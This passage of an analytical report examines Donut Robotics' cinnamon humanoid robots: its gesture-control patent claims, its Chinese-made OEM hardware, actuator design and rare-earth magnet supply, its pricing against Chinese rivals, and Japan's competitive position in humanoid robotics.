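This is still weak evidence of a first. Google has offered free finger-tracking software since 2019, and a student could connect it to a small humanoid without much trouble, so someone had probably done so by January 2026. University theses, hobbyists' videos and Chinese patent filings would be good places to look for an earlier example, and one dated example would be enough to disprove the claim.

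### What a patent application establishes

A patent application proves that a company has asked for a patent. The October release doesn't include the application's number, filing date or claims (the numbered sentences that define what the applicant wants to protect), and news coverage doesn't appear to include them either.

| Stage in Japan | When it happens | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
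| Filing | When the company chooses | Only what the company announces |
| Publication | Normally 18 months after filing | The filing date, the description of the invention and the claims |
| Examination | After a request, which must come within three years of filing | The examiner's objections and the company's replies, once the application is public |
| Grant | If the examiner accepts the claims and the company pays the fee | The final claims, which may be narrower than the original ones |

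If Donut Robotics filed a patent application on 21 January 2026, the day it launched cinnamon 1, the Japan Patent Office would normally publish it in July 2027. If the company filed just before the October release, the office would normally publish it in April 2028. Any patent application it filed before June 2025 should already be public in J-PlatPat, the free database of Japanese patents. The company can request early publication or post the text on its website.

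A patent examiner judges whether an invention is new only after someone requests an examination, not when the office receives the application. If nobody requests one within three years, the application lapses. Startups can ask for faster treatment, so a patent could appear before the 18 months are up.

#### Novelty

The examiner compares each claim with the prior art, which is everything made public anywhere in the world before the filing date. A claim lacks novelty if a single earlier publication, product or public demonstration contained every feature of that claim.

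If the company claimed as new "a walking humanoid with a camera, which recognises a hand gesture and performs the movement assigned to that gesture", the claim would fail however well cinnamon 1 performed, because Honda's 2002 announcement describes all of those features in one robot, ASIMO.

The company could narrow the claim by adding that the robot counts raised fingers and chooses its movement from the number. Honda's announcement doesn't mention counting fingers, so it wouldn't disprove the narrower claim, but other earlier work still could.

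An unfinished project such as MILVA can also count as prior art if a specialist could have used its published description to build what the claim covers.

Prior art also includes the company's own publicity. A post reproduced by Robotic Gizmos shows that people were discussing "Silent Gesture Control" on launch day. If the company filed a patent application after that day, the launch could count against it, to the extent that the launch revealed how the invention works. Japanese law lets applicants exclude their own disclosures from the year before filing, but they must request this when they file. European law has no general exception like this, so a late filing could cause more trouble there.

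#### Inventive step

A new claim also needs an inventive step, meaning a specialist in the field could not easily have arrived at the invention from what was already known. The examiner usually starts with the most similar earlier technology, identifies the differences, and considers whether a specialist would have had a reason to make those changes.

An examiner could start with ASIMO when assessing the finger-counting claim. The claim differs from ASIMO in counting fingers, and software for doing that was widely available by 2026. This software has the same purpose as ASIMO's gesture recognition, which is to let a machine interpret hand gestures, so a specialist would have had an obvious reason to add it. The claim would probably fail unless the company could point to a technical difficulty it had overcome.

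The cart example has a similar weakness. Honda (2005) announced a version of ASIMO that could carry objects using a cart, three years after the version that obeyed gestures. An examiner could ask whether using a gesture to start the cart function was just an obvious combination of the two. A claim about how the robot finds the right cart, or avoids people while pushing it, would have a better chance because it would address a harder problem.

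The company could argue that its combination works unexpectedly well. Examiners consider such advantages, but they would expect the application to explain where the improvement comes from. Arguing that the combination is useful in noisy places would not help much, since Boehme and colleagues had already made that argument in 1998.

Even a granted patent would show only that an examiner had found no sufficient reason to reject particular claims, not that cinnamon 1 was the first gesture-controlled humanoid. Anyone can file an opposition within six months of the patent's publication, and competitors can later ask the patent office to invalidate it. Challengers might produce an old thesis or a foreign product manual that the examiner missed.

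### The case for a narrower first

Donut Robotics could still have invented something even though ASIMO came first, because inventors regularly patent improvements to old technologies. The company's strongest argument is that its particular method of gesture control is new, although people had controlled robots with gestures before. It would have to identify what is new about the method, because several of the obvious candidates have precedents.

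| Possible feature | Earlier robot | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Attending only to someone who faces the robot | MILVA, only partly built | Boehme and colleagues |
| Ignoring hand movements that aren't commands | The robot controlled with a data glove | *An Architecture for Gesture Based Control of Mobile Robots* |
| Treating known people differently from strangers | ASIMO | Associated Press |
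| Resolving doubt about which object a person means | NAO | Canal and colleagues |

The third row matters because the newer cinnamon 2 reportedly obeys gestures only from registered users. ASIMO could recognise about ten registered faces in 2002, and Honda's chief engineer told reporters that it wouldn't follow strangers. This makes the general idea of linking obedience to identity look less original, although the two functions aren't quite the same. The engineer was talking about following people, and neither Honda's announcement nor the Associated Press report says that ASIMO checked a person's face before obeying a pointing gesture.

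Taking orders from a registered worker standing behind the robot is more likely to be a world first. Face recognition doesn't work from behind, so if Donut Robotics has another reliable way to connect a hand signal to the right person, the precedent of ASIMO would weaken its claim much less. The company could also have a new way of handling several people giving orders from different directions, which its representative mentioned in July.

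These features would support a different claim from the one in the July headline. The July demonstration didn't include registered-user control, so the company would have to show which robot had that feature and when.

A combination can also be new without being important. Donut Robotics may have been the first to build a 170 cm humanoid that bows when shown two fingers, but the height and the bow don't solve any problem in gesture control. Adding details to a claim makes it easier to call something a first, but makes that first less interesting. Inventive step is the more useful test here because it requires the added details to be more than an easy variation.

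The application's claims and filing date would be the best place to start. The company could also name the closest earlier system and explain what cinnamon does differently, preferably with a test of both methods using the same gloves, masks and crowds. Once the application is public and an examiner has reviewed it, the examiner's objections will show which earlier technology the examiner considers closest. The company will then have to explain the difference in technical terms in its replies, which it has not yet done in its publicity.

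## The imported body, its parts and its price

cinnamon 1 runs Japanese software in an imported body. On its website, Donut Robotics describes the robot as its own AI in an "overseas OEM body", meaning hardware that another manufacturer makes and the buyer sells under its own brand. The same web page also advertises "domestically produced humanoid robots", which describes the company's plans better than the robot it launched in January.

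### Where the robot comes from

Mizuho Bank's *ヒューマノイド産業再興戦略* (2026), a study of how Japan could revive its humanoid industry, reports that cinnamon 1 is produced in China under an OEM arrangement. News On Japan reported in September that cinnamon 2's hardware also comes from China under an OEM arrangement, but that the robot is assembled in Japan. A week later, the October release carried by APOC Wire said the company was still beginning assembly in Japan, so it is unclear how much of the work has moved to Japan.

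None of these sources names the manufacturer. A resemblance to another company's robot wouldn't identify it either, because one factory can sell the same frame to several brands, each of which can order its own outer shell.

"Developed in-house" is also a loose description of the AI. Ono told News On Japan that Japanese companies don't need to build large foundation models (general-purpose AI models trained on huge amounts of data) from scratch, because they can adapt open-source or Western ones. Donut Robotics doesn't appear to have said whether cinnamon's VLM started as someone else's model. If it did, the in-house work would be adapting that model and writing the software around it. Small companies normally work this way, but it would make the robot less Japanese than the label suggests.

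A July slide shows that Donut Robotics also wants to run a single "donut AI Platform" on its own humanoids and on American and Chinese ones. Conversation and scene description could move between bodies fairly easily, because they mostly need a camera, a microphone and a speaker. Walking is harder to transfer, because the developer would have to retrain a controller like SONIC for each new robot's weights, joint limits and motors.

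The platform plan is hard to combine with the company's other promise, to make both hardware and software entirely in Japan "in the near future". The company could sell software to other manufacturers and a Japanese body to customers who insist on one, but designing a humanoid body is expensive, and the company lists its capital as only $2 million.

### Chips, assembly and design

The October release describes modifying the chips and starting assembly in Japan as steps towards a Japan-made robot. News On Japan adds that the company plans design changes in 2027. None of these steps requires joints made in Japan.

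| Change | What it could alter | What would probably stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Different chips | The speed of the AI, control over its software and where its data can go | The strength and range of the joints |
| Assembly in Japan | Inspection, repair times and stocks of spare parts | The origin of most parts |
| A new design | Size, reach, camera positions and the freedom to change supplier | The origin of the parts, unless the supplier changes too |
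| Japanese actuators | Precision, durability, weight and price | The need for imported magnet materials |

The release doesn't specify which chips the company will modify. Replacing the main computer would be most useful for security patrols, where the robot handles photographs of people. A cautious customer would still want to inspect the smaller circuit boards in the joints and cameras.

Assembly alone may not justify a "made in Japan" label. Japan's rules against misleading origin labels base origin on where the work that substantially changed the product took place, and simple assembly of parts does not count. Building and calibrating the joints in Japan would be a much stronger case for the label than bolting imported arms to an imported torso.

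Others face this choice too. *AIロボティクス検討会 第２回事務局資料*, a paper from Japan's economy ministry (METI) for one of its expert panels, records a call for debate on whether to save money by accepting foreign parts and OEM manufacturing or to develop good, cheap Japanese suppliers.

### Inside an actuator

An actuator drives one joint, so a humanoid needs dozens of them. METI's *AIロボティクス検討会 参考資料* (2025) rates actuators and sensors as the parts that both make up a high share of manufacturing cost and greatly affect performance.

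The battery powers the driver, a circuit that switches current between the motor's copper coils in a set order. This produces a rotating magnetic field, which turns a rotor fitted with permanent magnets. A larger current gives more torque. The rotor turns the reduction gear, which turns the joint more slowly but with more torque. A bearing carries the weight of the limb, and an encoder measures the joint's angle so the driver can correct it.

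The motor needs the gear because small motors are fast but weak. Suppose a 70 kg robot stands on one bent leg, with its weight acting 14 cm behind the knee. If nearly all the weight is above the knee, the joint has to supply about

70 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.14 m = 96 newton-metres

A small motor might produce 2.5 newton-metres at 3,000 revolutions per minute. With a 50:1 gear that loses 20% of the power to friction,

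joint torque = 2.5 × 50 × 0.8 = 100 newton-metres

joint speed = 3,000 ÷ 50 = 60 revolutions per minute

That is just enough to hold the robot up, and the knee can still bend through 90 degrees in a quarter of a second. Without the gear, the motor would need about 38 times its normal torque. Torque rises roughly in line with current, but the heat in the coils rises with the square of the current, so the motor would produce nearly 1,500 times as much heat and burn out.

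A high gear ratio also makes the joint stiff against sudden impacts. The rotor's inertia, or resistance to acceleration, is multiplied at the joint by the square of the ratio. Behind a 50:1 gear, a rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² resists a shove as much as a 1 kg weight at the end of a half-metre rod. When the foot lands hard, the knee can't give way quickly, and the gear teeth take much of the shock.

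Many recent humanoids therefore use quasi-direct-drive actuators, which combine a strong motor with a low-ratio planetary gear, in which small gears circle a central one. At 10:1, the same rotor would add a twenty-fifth as much resistance, but the motor would produce about a fifth as much torque at the joint. Designers therefore use a wider motor, usually with more magnet material.

Other gears suit other joints. According to METI, harmonic drives, which use a thin flexible toothed ring, are compact and have very little backlash, the play between gear teeth. Cycloidal gears cope better with heavy loads and shocks. Backlash of 0.1 degrees at the hip would let a foot 90 cm away move by 1.6 mm. That much play would go unnoticed when a robot waves, but a robot needs less to thread a screw or step along a plank.

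### Japanese and Chinese suppliers

Japanese companies have a strong position in precision robot parts. Mizuho reproduces 2022 figures for four products: precision reduction gears, direct-drive motors, force sensors for robots, and linear guides, which are rails that keep a sliding part straight. Japanese companies held between 36% and 74% of world sales by value, depending on the product, while Chinese companies held at most 13% for any of the four. The Cabinet Secretariat's robotics strategy, *AIロボティクス戦略*, also counts the supply chain for parts and materials among Japan's strengths.

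Those figures are four years old and mostly reflect demand from ordinary industrial robots. A humanoid has to carry all its gears and fit some of them inside a finger, while a factory arm stands on a fixed base and can use heavier ones. Mizuho notes that existing industrial parts are often unsuitable for humanoids for this reason, and that Tesla and Unitree have developed their own actuators.

Several Japanese suppliers are adapting. Harmonic Drive Systems, whose gears Honda used in ASIMO, is developing smaller, lighter versions and hopes to sell precise gears for hands and efficient ones for legs. MinebeaMitsumi makes small bearings, gears and sensors and has shown its own robot hand. Mizuho also lists Nidec and Mabuchi among the motor makers that have publicly discussed humanoids, which doesn't mean they are ready to supply parts for them.

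METI reports that Chinese companies are the main suppliers of quasi-direct-drive actuators, the type that many new humanoids use. Mizuho cites a 2025 estimate by the Singaporean bank DBS that more than 80% of components such as actuators and batteries in Chinese humanoids come from China. Participants on METI's panel thought that China had a considerable share of cheap, less precise products but that Japan could still win where precision matters.

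This evidence only partly supports an expert's claim in the July programme, reported by News On Japan, that important components in American robots are often made in Japan. The market shares make the claim believable for robots in general, and Mizuho reports that humanoid makers have been approaching component suppliers in various countries. But neither Mizuho nor METI names an American humanoid and the Japanese parts in it. ASIMO, Mizuho's clearest example of a humanoid with Japanese gears, was itself Japanese. Tesla decided to develop its own actuators, which suggests that American companies don't necessarily depend on Japan for whole joints, although Tesla could still buy bearings or gears there.

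The company's representative suggested combining Japanese actuators with overseas bodies to make more capable hardware. This is possible, but the new actuator has to fit the same space and communicate with the same computer. If it is heavier or responds more slowly, engineers also have to adjust or retrain the walking controller. The hands and wrists might be the best places to start, because the precision of Japanese actuators is most useful there and a mistake is less likely to make the robot fall.

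### Rare earths in the motors

Most compact robot motors use magnets made from neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium is a rare earth, one of 17 metals that often occur together in ore and are difficult to separate. It makes up about 27% by weight of the basic magnetic compound, Nd₂Fe₁₄B. Iron provides most of the magnetism, while neodymium helps hold it in one direction so the field from the motor's coils doesn't weaken the magnet.

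Heat makes the magnet easier to demagnetize, so manufacturers often add dysprosium or terbium, two scarcer elements known as heavy rare earths, to magnets that have to work at high temperatures. The quantities per robot are modest. A humanoid with 31 joint motors and 50 grams of magnet in each would contain about 1.6 kg of magnets, including 0.4 kg of neodymium. But a missing magnet, however cheap, stops production of the whole actuator.

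China accounted for about 60% of the mining and 91% of the refining of rare earths used in magnets in 2024, according to International Energy Agency estimates. It also made about 94% of the world's sintered permanent magnets, the strong type formed by pressing and heating metal powder. Ore from a new mine elsewhere may therefore still have to go to China for separation. METI's panel paper calls motor technology a clear Japanese strength but warns about rare-earth supply.

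In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Neodymium was not on the list. China announced wider controls in October 2025, then suspended them until 10 November 2026, and their status since then is uncertain. In January 2026 it also banned exports to Japan of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, if they were for military users or would strengthen Japan's armed forces.

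The January ban could affect a company that describes its robots carelessly. The roadmap in Donut Robotics' July slides has a column headed "military and disaster response", and a Chinese official deciding on a licence might notice the word "military". All the tasks in that column are relief work, such as clearing rubble and carrying stretchers, and the corresponding METI chart mentions only disaster response.

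The April controls apply more to materials and magnets than to finished machines, so an importer of complete Chinese bodies is less exposed than a Japanese factory that has to buy magnets for its own actuators. If Donut Robotics switched to Japanese joints, it would depend less on a Chinese robot manufacturer, but its new suppliers might depend on Chinese magnets.

### Motors with fewer rare earths

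Removing the heavy rare earths is the easier goal. In 2016, Honda and Daido Steel announced a hybrid-car motor whose neodymium magnets contained no dysprosium or terbium. Daido made the magnets' crystals much finer, which helps the magnets stay magnetized when hot, and Honda redesigned the motor to suit them.

The drawback is a smaller margin for heat. A robot's knee is small and enclosed, with less room for cooling than a car has, and the motor keeps drawing current whenever the robot stands with its legs bent. A developer could add cooling, use a larger motor or make the robot rest more often.

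Removing all the rare earths reduces performance more. Ferrite magnets, which are mainly iron oxide, are cheap and widely available, but their magnetic field is only about 0.4 tesla, compared with about 1.3 for a good neodymium magnet. If torque falls in proportion, the knee motor described above would produce about 0.8 newton-metres instead of 2.5. After the 50:1 gear, the joint would produce about 31 newton-metres, a third of what it needs to hold the robot on one leg.

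Engineers could restore the torque with about three times the current, but the coils would produce roughly ten times the heat. They could instead raise the gear ratio to about 160:1, which would slow the joint to fewer than 20 revolutions per minute and make it much stiffer against impacts. A larger motor would avoid both problems but add weight to the leg. Ferrite motors suit a wheeled base or a cooling fan better than a humanoid's knee.

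Some carmakers avoid permanent magnets by using coils on the rotor as well. These coils need their own current to create a magnetic field, which uses energy and adds heat. That is a serious disadvantage in a humanoid whose battery lasts two or three hours.

### The 18 million yen price

Donut Robotics announced a price of ¥18 million for cinnamon 1 in January 2026, according to Mizuho. Unitree's H2 is a similar size, at 182 cm and 70 kg, and costs $29,900. At Mizuho's exchange rate of ¥150 to the dollar, that is about ¥4.5 million, or a quarter of cinnamon 1's price. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a robotics newsletter, reported the same list price for the standard H2 in October and a battery life of roughly three hours.

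Other humanoids also cost much less. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH’s full-size research-grade humanoid robot to hit market in Q2* (2025) gives a starting price of 299,000 yuan for Tien Kung, a research robot of the same height as cinnamon 1. *VIDEOS* (Culverhouse, 2025) lists Unitree's R1 at $5,900, but the R1 is much smaller and poorly suited to replacing a construction worker.

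| Robot | Published price | Approximate price in yen | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| cinnamon 1 | ¥18 million | ¥18 million | The robot. Setup, training, maintenance and tax are unclear |
| Unitree H2 | $29,900 | ¥4.5 million | The standard model. Delivery, import costs and local support are unclear |
| UBTECH Tien Kung | From 299,000 yuan | ¥6.3 million | The basic research model, at its 2025 preorder price |
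| 1X Neo | $20,000 | ¥3 million | A home robot, with terms set for American buyers |
| Unitree R1 | From $5,900 | ¥0.9 million | The basic model, at its 2025 launch price |

Humanoid.Guide's unverified entry for cinnamon 1 lists a price of $165,000. At ¥150 to the dollar, that would be nearly ¥25 million. It would match the price Donut Robotics announced only if a dollar were worth about ¥109. The site also classes the robot as a prototype, while Donut Robotics calls it mass-produced. The company's price is safer to use.

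The real price difference is smaller than the headline difference if cinnamon 1 comes with substantial support. A Japanese factory might need someone to map the building, set up gestures, train staff and repair the robot within a day. Unitree has also sold its smaller G1 in a basic version and more expensive versions that developers can program, so the cheapest H2 may not accept custom software. But the ¥13.5 million difference would pay for a lot of engineering. Donut Robotics hasn't published what it pays for the body, so outsiders can't tell how much of the price goes to hardware, support or profit.

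Spread over five years, cinnamon 1 would cost ¥300,000 a month before electricity, repairs and supervision, which is close to a typical full-time monthly wage in Japan. To recover the cost, an employer would need it to replace most of one person's work or to work longer hours. The company's older customer-service robot, cinnamon guide, costs ¥2.2 million, or from ¥62,000 a month, and can be useful without walking or lifting anything.

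A robot can succeed despite a high initial price. Mizuho says Japan's first industrial robot, the Kawasaki-Unimate, cost ¥12 million, or about ¥30 million in today's money, and could lift only 12 kg. Carmakers and electronics companies kept investing in robots because they were short of workers, and manufacturers improved the machines to meet their demands. Unlike cinnamon 1, however, the Unimate didn't have to compete with a foreign robot at a quarter of its price.

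cinnamon 1 would need a 75% price cut to match the H2. METI cites an estimate that average industrial robot prices fell by about 80%, but this took from 1995 to 2017. In its own market forecast, Mizuho assumes that a humanoid will cost ¥5 million in 2040. The H2 is already cheaper than that.

Moving production to Japan could make the gap harder to close. Mizuho expects some savings from mass production in China but considers the price after a move to Japan unclear. MinebeaMitsumi's forecast gives a rough idea of the difficulty. The company expects 1.42 million humanoids to be in use by 2030 and estimates a ¥3 trillion market for the kinds of parts it makes, or about ¥2.1 million per robot. That is nearly half the price of an H2, excluding the remaining parts, assembly and software.

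Mizuho advises Japanese manufacturers to find work for which customers will pay more, because some price difference will probably remain even after mass production. For Donut Robotics, that could mean a site where precision or trusted local support is worth the extra money. Customers are unlikely to pay more for waving, bowing and describing a room, since a much cheaper robot could run similar software.

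### The launch of cinnamon 2

In September, Donut Robotics planned to unveil cinnamon 2 formally in October and start leasing it by the end of 2026. The October release was vaguer about the unveiling date. By early December, before the leasing deadline, there appeared to be no public report of a first lease or of a formal unveiling since the August preview.

Leasing would suit a robot that is changing this quickly. A new design is due in 2027, so a customer who bought cinnamon 2 in December could own an outdated model within months, whereas a lease could include a replacement. News On Japan's report doesn't give a monthly fee or any lease terms. A customer would need to know who pays for repairs, whether the contract includes software updates, and whether spare parts for the Chinese-made body will remain available after the redesign.

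## Japan's position against China and the United States

An expert on the July programme said that China was believed to hold about 90% of the humanoid robot market, and that the United States was pursuing higher quality. The 90% figure is about right for robots made or shipped. It is less reliable as a guide to who earns the most money, and even less reliable as a guide to who has robots that can do a worker's job.

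### China's share of shipments

The figure fits 2025 best. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, estimates that China produced 12,800 humanoids that year, about 90% of the world total. Barclays put China's share at around 85%, according to Fortune (2026).

China's share has probably grown since then, although research firms disagree widely about the number of robots shipped. Counterpoint Research (2026) published a count for the first half of 2026. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) summarises a count by the market research firm IDC, and GDN Online carries one by Smart Analytics Global, a Californian firm. Two Chinese industry groups reported much higher numbers, which appear in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

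| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Chinese makers' share |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | Over 97% |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | At least 86%, from the five largest makers alone |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | 95% |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 from Chinese makers | No world total |
| Committee of 100 | Over 40,000 from China | 97% |

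The highest count is more than twice the lowest. Much of the gap probably comes from differing definitions, since researchers can include or leave out wheeled models and small educational robots. The Chinese groups also have an interest in reporting a large number. But every count that gives a share has the same leader.

ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026), a Russian news agency report, gives Counterpoint's latest count of humanoid robot shipments as more than 16,000 for the third quarter and more than 38,000 for the year so far. AgiBot shipped 28.8% of the quarter's robots, Unitree 26.1%, UBTECH 19.8%, Booster Robotics 5.3% and Galbot 5%. All five companies are Chinese, and together they shipped 85% of the quarter's total. China's share would pass 90% if Chinese makers accounted for just over a third of the rest.

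IDC's 77.9% figure, reported in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), is the share of robots sold to buyers in China. The 95% figure is the share made by Chinese companies, so the two are not competing estimates. Together they imply that Chinese companies supplied at least 77% of the humanoids sold outside China. Even if every robot sold in China was Chinese-made, Chinese companies must have sold another 17.1% of the world total abroad, where buyers took only 22.1%.

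cinnamon 1 would be awkward to place in any of these counts. A researcher who goes by brand would call it Japanese, and one who goes by factory would call it Chinese.

### Revenue and useful work

A share of units exaggerates the position of whoever sells the cheaper robot. Suppose one country sells 90 robots at $20,000 each and another sells 10 at $100,000:

revenue share = (90 × $20,000) ÷ (90 × $20,000 + 10 × $100,000) = $1.8 million ÷ $2.8 million = 64%

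The first country has 90% of the units but less than two-thirds of the money.

The real market is less evenly split than that. IDC put worldwide revenue for the first half of 2026 at more than $740 million, or just under $30,000 per robot. If the 5% of robots from outside China had sold for an average of $100,000, those roughly 1,250 machines would have brought in about $125 million, or 17% of the total, leaving China with 83%. Because it counts only sales, the estimate leaves out robots that companies build for their own factories and laboratories, which probably makes the American industry look smaller than it is.

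Most of the robots don't yet do the kind of work Donut Robotics has in mind. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% went to entertainment, data production and research, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. IDC likewise puts research, education, performances and government data centres at 69%, down from 83.8% in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). An earlier TechNode (2026) item instead puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, though "commercial" may include robots that companies rent out for shows.

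Humanoids in factories are still slow. UBTECH said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*. China made 556,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2025, or 43 for every humanoid. Its lead is therefore in making and selling humanoids cheaply, and no country has yet shown that humanoids can replace factory or construction workers in large numbers. This leaves Japan more room to compete than the 90% figure suggests, although companies that already ship thousands of robots discover faults sooner.

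### How Japan lost its early lead

In 1973, researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo completed WABOT-1, usually considered the first full-size humanoid robot. It could walk slowly, grip objects and hold a simple conversation in Japanese. Honda began its own research on walking machines in 1986 and showed ASIMO in 2000. By 2002, when ASIMO could respond to gestures, few companies had a comparable robot.

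Honda rented ASIMO out for events and receptions but never found it a job that would justify mass production. Japan had some of the world's most advanced humanoids, but after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the first robots to inspect the damaged reactor buildings were American tracked machines. Honda stopped developing ASIMO in 2018 and retired it from public shows in 2022.

Japan also lost a promising successor when Google bought Schaft, a company founded by University of Tokyo roboticists. Schaft won the trials of an American disaster-robot competition in December 2013, just after the purchase, but Google closed it five years later without a commercial humanoid.

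Meanwhile, the technology changed to favour cheaper hardware. Honda's engineers relied on precise joints and carefully calculated steps, whereas newer developers train robots in simulation, as was done for SONIC, which can make up for a less precise body. Unitree and its rivals could then build humanoids from parts they already made in quantity for robot dogs.

ABC News' *Humanoids dance and thread needles* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were the main attraction at a Tokyo robotics summit in May. They had refined technology first developed in Japan and the United States, often to mass-produce it more cheaply. Tim Hornyak, who has written a book on Japanese robots, blamed "Galapagos syndrome", in which Japanese products evolve in isolation and then fail abroad. He thought a Japanese mass-market humanoid would now be "a bit too little too late".

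The diagnosis is only partly convincing. Japanese makers of industrial robots faced the same domestic market, yet sold their machines worldwide. ASIMO failed in Japan too, because customers there, like those elsewhere, had little use for an expensive walking robot.

Japan is strong in industrial robots, but the popular figure of about 70% for its global market share may not describe the current market as a whole. News On Japan's *Physical AI Takes Center Stage at Osaka Robot Exhibition* attributes the figure to METI. If China's 556,000 robots made up all of the remaining 30%, the world would have produced about 1.85 million in a year, more than three times the roughly 540,000 that factories installed in 2024. The 70% must come from an older year or a narrower definition.

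### Japanese projects and their Chinese robots

Honda still works on robotics, but its aim is now smaller than a whole humanoid. At the Tokyo summit it demonstrated a motorised four-fingered hand that could thread a needle and screw tiny bolts on and off. Chinese companies were showing similar hands nearby. Keisuke Tsuta, an assistant chief engineer at Honda, said that Honda's was more durable and powerful. Those are the right qualities to compete on if customers need a hand that survives years of factory work. A public endurance test against the Chinese hands would show whether he is right.

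The telecoms company KDDI and Avita, a company founded by the Osaka University roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, use Google's Gemini models in their humanoid so that the Japanese partners can concentrate on how it deals with people. Enactic, a Tokyo startup founded in July 2025, is trying to do more itself. According to News On Japan, it has 17 employees and develops both robot hardware and the software to train it.

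Larger manufacturers are adding AI to machines they already sell. Fanuc and Yaskawa Electric, two of the world's biggest makers of industrial robots, are working with NVIDIA on robots that can recognise their surroundings and adjust their movements, according to News On Japan's *Japanese Firms Increase Focus on Automation and AI*. Their robot arms don't walk, but the companies already have customers, service engineers and decades of safety records for them. If Japan regains ground in physical AI, it may well do so with machines like these before it does with humanoids.

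Japanese companies that want a humanoid now often start with a Chinese one. GMO, an AI and robotics company in Tokyo, is preparing a humanoid to help Japan Airlines with cargo and other airport tasks. ABC News reports that the robot's inner workings all come from the Chinese company Unitree. Donut Robotics takes much the same approach with cinnamon 1.

Buying a Chinese robot body is sensible for a company that wants to learn quickly what a humanoid can do at an airport. The company gets a working machine years before it could design one, and it keeps whatever it learns about luggage, aircraft and staff. But the Chinese supplier gets the revenue and possibly the fault reports, which help it improve the next model. A Japanese company that later wants to build its own body will have to catch up with that supplier.

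At the summit, Ishiguro also argued in Japan's favour that its public is unusually receptive to robots. A Pew survey cited by ABC News found that about 28% of people in Japan were anxious about AI, compared with 50% in the United States. This acceptance should bring forward the first trials in shops and nursing homes, but it doesn't favour Japanese robots, because Unitree can sell to the same customers.

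### China's state support and production

China is building a humanoid robot industry by supporting both supply and demand. Fortune reports that this support is in line with the country's plan for 2026 to 2030, which names humanoid robots among the technologies to advance. In March 2025 the government announced a venture fund intended to attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. Humanoids would share that money with other technologies, including AI and quantum computing, and much of it is expected to come from local governments and private investors.

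IDC names government data collection centres as an important destination for current humanoid shipments. People there guide the robots through everyday and industrial tasks and record the movements for training. The government is thus an early customer for robot makers and gets training data in return.

The two leading makers are now too large to dismiss as subsidised experiments. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts AgiBot's total production at 20,000 robots by September. The company's revenue for the first half of 2026 was close to 2 billion yuan (about $300 million), nearly twice its revenue for all of 2025. Unitree made a net profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.817 billion in the first nine months, a margin of about 21%. Some of their customers depend on public money, so these results don't show that private demand alone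 would support either company.

Charm Care invested ¥300 million (about $2 million) in Donut Robotics, while AgiBot took in roughly 150 times as much in half a year.

Chinese companies are also moving beyond performances into factory work. According to Counterpoint, AgiBot has groups of G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car components, and Galbot has tested a robot on battery lines at CATL. UBTECH raised its 2026 target for the Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. By Counterpoint's figures, the company shipped about 970 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year and about 3,200 in the third quarter.

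The weakness of this strategy is duplication. China's economic planning agency warned in November 2025 that the country had more than 150 humanoid makers, many with similar products. Some of them will fail, and their customers may be left with robots nobody repairs. Even so, the competition keeps prices low, which makes it hard for a Japanese company to sell a similar machine for four times as much.

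### American companies and their models

American companies ship far fewer humanoids than Chinese companies do. The research firm Omdia estimated that Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, while AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000. Counterpoint Research ranked Tesla fifth in the world that year, but it counted installations, which can include robots a company uses itself.

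The United States relies more on private investment. Figure announced in September 2025 that it had raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, over 50 times the whole industry's revenue for the first half of 2026. The federal government's most visible step so far is a Commerce Department investigation, opened the same month, into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, which could lead to tariffs.

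American humanoids have done some sustained factory and warehouse work. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, helping to build 30,000 cars. Agility Robotics reported the same month that its Digit robot had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. These were repetitive jobs in prepared areas, and Donut Robotics hopes to start with the same kind of work.

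It is hard to judge whether American robots are of higher quality, as the expert suggested in July, without testing rival robots on the same job. The United States has a clearer strength in the AI models and processors used for robots. Google and NVIDIA supply AI models, and NVIDIA also supplies the processors that many developers use to train them. NVIDIA's researchers, for example, tested their SONIC controller on a Unitree G1, a Chinese robot. Counting finished robots by country leaves out this American contribution.

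### The argument for Japanese factory data

Ono, the chief executive of Donut Robotics, and Shota Imai, whom News On Japan describes as a professor at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, argued in September that Japan can compete without matching the scale of China or the United States. Developers of language and image models can draw on much the same internet data, so they compete mainly on computing power and capital. Physical AI needs records of real work, which exist mostly inside factories. Developers need good relations with manufacturers and machinery makers to obtain these records, and Japan has many such companies.

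Ono would therefore adapt a foreign model with Japanese data, and Japanese companies would concentrate on the last stage of deployment, including safety and each industry's specialised knowledge. In July the company's representative gave the example of sushi chefs' delicate hand movements.

The plan avoids an expensive race that a small company would lose. But a Korean or German company can adapt the same foreign model, so Japan's advantage has to come from the data and the safety knowledge.

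#### Data in a usable form

Japan has plenty of industrial data. METI estimated in March 2026 that data held inside companies make up 60% of all data worldwide, and that manufacturing accounts for more than a fifth of that, which would put manufacturing's share of the world's data above 12%.

The volume of data is a poor guide to how much a robot can learn from it, however. A milling machine may record the load on its motor thousands of times a minute but not how a worker clamped the metal in place. A VLA learns best from images, instructions and robot movements recorded together.

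| Existing or new record | What it is good for | What a humanoid would still need |
|---|---|---|
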